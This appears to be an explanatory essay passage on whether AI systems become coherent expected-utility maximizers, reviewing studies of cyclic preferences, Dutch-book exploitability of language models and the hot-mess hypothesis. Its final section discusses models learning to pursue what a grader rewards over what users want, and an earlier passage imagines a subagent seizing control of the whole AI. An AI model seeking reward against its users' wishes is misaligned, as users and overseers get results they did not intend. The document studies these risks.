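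His second objection is that removing incoherence can take more computation than it is worth. Eric Drexler, another writer on AI, has suggested keeping AI systems safe by optimizing them to use few computing resources, which would be a good reason to leave small inconsistencies in place. But computing keeps getting cheaper, so developers would have to keep treating it as more expensive than it is, and anyone who stopped would gain an advantage over the rest.

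Finally, developers may not want a coherent AI, or may not know how to make one safely. Dai's example is a proposal by the computer scientist Peter Eckersley for AI systems that are uncertain about morality. A randomly chosen subagent, representing one moral theory, would make each decision, so the AI's choices would be inconsistent by design. Dai warns that one subagent might use its turn to rebuild the whole AI around its own theory, or that several might agree to merge.

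Developers can also build inconsistency into training accidentally. They often use one language model to judge another's answers, and *Back to Blackwell* (2026) points out that such judges frequently rank answers in a cycle. If a judge ranks answer A above B, B above C, and C above A, there is no best answer for the model to learn. One existing remedy trains the model to do as well as possible against whichever rival answer is hardest to beat. In this example, the model would give each answer a third of the time, so that it wins half of its comparisons on average against any rival. *Back to Blackwell* extends this idea to judges that score several qualities at once. The method doesn't remove the judge's cycle, and the resulting model favors none of the three answers.

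### Which losses lower a training score

A training process corrects a preference only if acting on it lowers the model's score. Suppose developers train a model to trade in a simulated market and score it by its final balance. If it buys back its own goods at $60 a round, as the dean's short-sighted candidate did, its balance will fall sharply and training will strongly discourage the behavior. But the model could avoid the loss just by learning never to buy back something it has sold, and its preferences among goods outside the market would stay the same.

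The payment that the dean extracted up front would hardly affect the score, because an ordinary simulated market would almost never produce the list of offers needed to extract it. Training would also not select against a preferential gap if the model remembers what it has turned down and so never loses anything from the gap.

Losses to a predictor could matter more than they seem, because developers often train a model against copies of itself, and a copy is a good predictor. In the sale of the two boxes, a model loses 25 cents on average by buying and nothing by declining. A training process that reinforces whatever earned more money would teach the model to decline, whichever decision theory its developers accept.

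Developers could also penalize exploitability directly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models on the amount they would lose to a Dutch book, with an adversary that searches for inconsistencies in their probabilities. This would remove flaws that no real bookmaker would find, but it would do so because developers chose to measure coherence, which is not the reason the coherence argument gives. The training also targets probabilities, so it could leave cyclic preferences in place.

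*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers a model whose present probabilities differ from the ones it should expect to hold after learning more, like the diner who planned to update in the wrong way. Let D be the largest difference for any event. Under the paper's betting rules, which limit how much the model can owe, an exploiter can guarantee itself at most D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth, or about 4.8% if D is 0.05. Small inconsistencies therefore lead to small certain losses, which a noisy training signal may not pick up.

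### Preferences among five hundred outcomes

The most influential study of coherence in language models is still *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

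They also tested whether models valued gambles at their expected utility, by comparing each model's utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average of its utilities for the possible results. The two were closer in more capable models, even when the models had to work out the probabilities themselves. To see whether models acted on these utilities, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

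We would expect these results if greater capability brought models closer to maximizing expected utility, but they do not show that avoiding losses is the cause. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that language models are trained on economics textbooks and many accounts of how people make economic decisions. A model could learn to choose like a textbook agent from those texts alone. Hadfield and Koh also cite research that casts doubt on whether models have stable preferences at all.

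The method has also drawn criticism. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each outcome has an average utility with some random variation around it, which treats every preference cycle as noise. Chawla and colleagues found cycles that remained after they controlled for the order of the options, the labels and the system prompts, which counts against this assumption. Mazeika and colleagues also asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. This procedure classifies a model that always picks the first option as indifferent, even though a seller could change the model's choice by reordering the options.

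The basic finding has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. But the paper reports a gap between these utilities and how the models behaved.

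Other researchers have found similar gaps between what models say they prefer and what they choose. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results, and found that preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions much better than their stated preferences did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites another study from the same year in which models' choices were only moderately coherent. These findings considerably weaken the evidence from stated preferences, because an exploiter makes money from what a model accepts, regardless of what it says it prefers.

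### Reasoning, mood and the order of the options

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether language models satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered immediately. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B came close to maximizing its expected winnings. It took a gamble when the average payout was higher than the sure amount, and switched sharply to the sure amount when the average payout was lower.

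The same model strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, the preference that Elga and Gustafsson showed could lead an agent to pay to avoid information. Its risk preferences were also easy to change. When a prompt told it to feel mild fear, it almost never gambled, and when a prompt told it to feel anger, it accepted some gambles that lose money on average. A trader who could write part of the prompt might therefore sell the model a 10% chance of $100 for $12 under the anger prompt, then buy the ticket back for $5 under the fear prompt, though nobody tried this. The model would lose $7 even if its preferences were consistent under each prompt.

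Buchanan and Foster found few cycles in models' choices between investments, but they did find that irrelevant details changed those choices. They sometimes added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the other two. This should not have affected how strongly a model preferred one of the original two to the other, but the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92 on a scale where 1 means no effect. When both portfolios were identical, most models nearly always picked the same position on the list. This costs nothing by itself, as Buchanan and Foster note, but a seller could use it to influence a choice between options that the model rates almost equally.

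They also fine-tuned a small Llama model to have a particular attitude to risk, and it closely matched the target. Developers can therefore directly give a model something like a chosen utility function, at least for simple portfolios, without relying on losses to produce one.

A different sort of inconsistency appears when models estimate prices for someone else. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items and for exchanging one item for another. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay $30 for a tent and $20 for a stove. To be consistent, it should estimate that they would pay $10 to exchange the stove for the tent. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' estimates. If the model instead estimated $18 for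 the exchange, an assistant relying on it might buy the stove for $20, pay $18 to exchange it for the tent, and sell the tent for $30, losing $8 of its user's money.

### Dutch books against forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, came closest to measuring exploitability in money. They showed fifteen models a stock's returns over the last sixty days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session so that no model could check one answer against another. They calculated the largest profit that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee, whatever the stock did.

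In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two add up to 0.7833. A bookmaker who buys a third of a $1 ticket on each separate event from the model, and sells it a third of a ticket on the combined event, is certain to make just over one cent.

The average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from about 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. One would expect this if training for accuracy also removed incoherence, but a correlation among fifteen models cannot establish that it does.

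Andrews and Sarkar also found that coherence depended on the prompt. Giving GPT-OSS-120B a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent, while adding a news headline about the company made them less so. Irrelevant details could increase a bookmaker's guaranteed profit tenfold. A developer who tested the model with one prompt could therefore badly underestimate what a bookmaker might gain with another.

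*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in simpler inconsistencies, such as giving different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event. Ramsey objected to the same fault in people whose choices depend on how their options are presented.

### Answers about predictors, and an experiment nobody ran

*A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld et al., 2024) includes questions whose answers all decision theorists accept and questions about choices on which CDT and EDT disagree. Models' views on the disputed choices varied widely, but models that answered more of the undisputed questions correctly tended to favor EDT. A model that followed EDT would refuse the seller's boxes but might pay the blackmailer who writes about termites. The dataset tests what models say about such cases, and a model that can explain why the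 boxes are a bad purchase might still buy one.

The researchers in these experiments measured inconsistent answers and in some cases calculated what an exploiter could have gained. None of them exploited a model through a sequence of offers disclosed to it in advance. Andrews and Sarkar state that nobody could trade on the forecasts they collected, and that the profits they report only measure incoherence.

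A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could find three goods that a model ranks in a cycle, give it one of them and some money, and announce the dean's three offers. They could see whether it pays at the start and whether keeping a record of earlier trades changes the result. They could then train it on its final balance and check whether cycles had also disappeared among goods it had never traded. If they had disappeared only among the goods traded in training, that would support Bales's view that AI will avoid exploitation mainly where exploitation is likely.

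### The hot mess hypothesis

In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents are generally less coherent, or more of a "hot mess". He asked one group to rank AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and other people to rank them by coherence. On average, the entities ranked as more intelligent were ranked as less coherent.

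These rankings are subjective, and coherence can mean several things. A large company may have departments that work against each other and still achieve far more than it did with ten employees. It may be less coherent in that sense than it was then, but it is not obviously easier to exploit or less able to reach its goals.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues replaced these judgements with a measurement. They gave models the same task at least thirty times and divided the errors into bias and variance. Bias is the part that stays the same across attempts, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. They call variance as a share of total error the model's error-incoherence.

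The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance, even when comparing attempts at the same question. In larger Qwen3 models, this share was lower on easy questions but the same or higher on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

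A model can improve even as variance makes up a rising share of its error. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a larger one has a total error of 0.10, of which 0.05 is variance. The larger model has less of both kinds of error, but its error-incoherence is 50%, compared with 25% for the smaller one. Averaging several answers reduces variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, which gives developers a simple remedy when a model can try again. They often can't use it when the model acts in the world, because the model can't undo its actions.

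Error-incoherence also differs from violating the axioms. A model that guesses a different answer each time it sees a hard physics question need not have cyclic preferences. But random choices can still lose money, as they did for the agent that tossed a coin between the egg and the album and lost a dollar one time in four. If long tasks make a model's choices more random, a trader might profit from those choices late in a task even if the model's answers to short questions are almost perfectly consistent.

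Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They tested only models from 2025, and current models complete much longer tasks, so the pattern may have changed. Their tasks also had clear right answers, so the training objective nearly matched the intended one. But when developers reward the wrong thing, Hägele and colleagues expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve.

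### Seeking reward without an exploiter

One such bias would be a tendency to seek reward itself. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which reinforces whatever behavior earned the reward. A strategy that earns reward in every training environment gets reinforced more often than a habit that works in only one. More varied training might therefore favor general strategies, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

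Researchers could test this by taking versions of a model from different stages of its training and teaching each one that its grader rewards one thing and its users want another. If later versions did what the grader rewards more often, that would suggest training was teaching the model to seek reward.

A model that did this consistently across many situations would be goal-directed, even if nobody had exploited it or threatened to. Varied training is also Dai's suggested remedy for an AI that chooses consistently only in familiar situations, so it could make a model both more coherent and more interested in reward. But a model could pursue reward wherever it found a grader and still have circular preferences among three factory sites, as long as no grader ever scored that choice.
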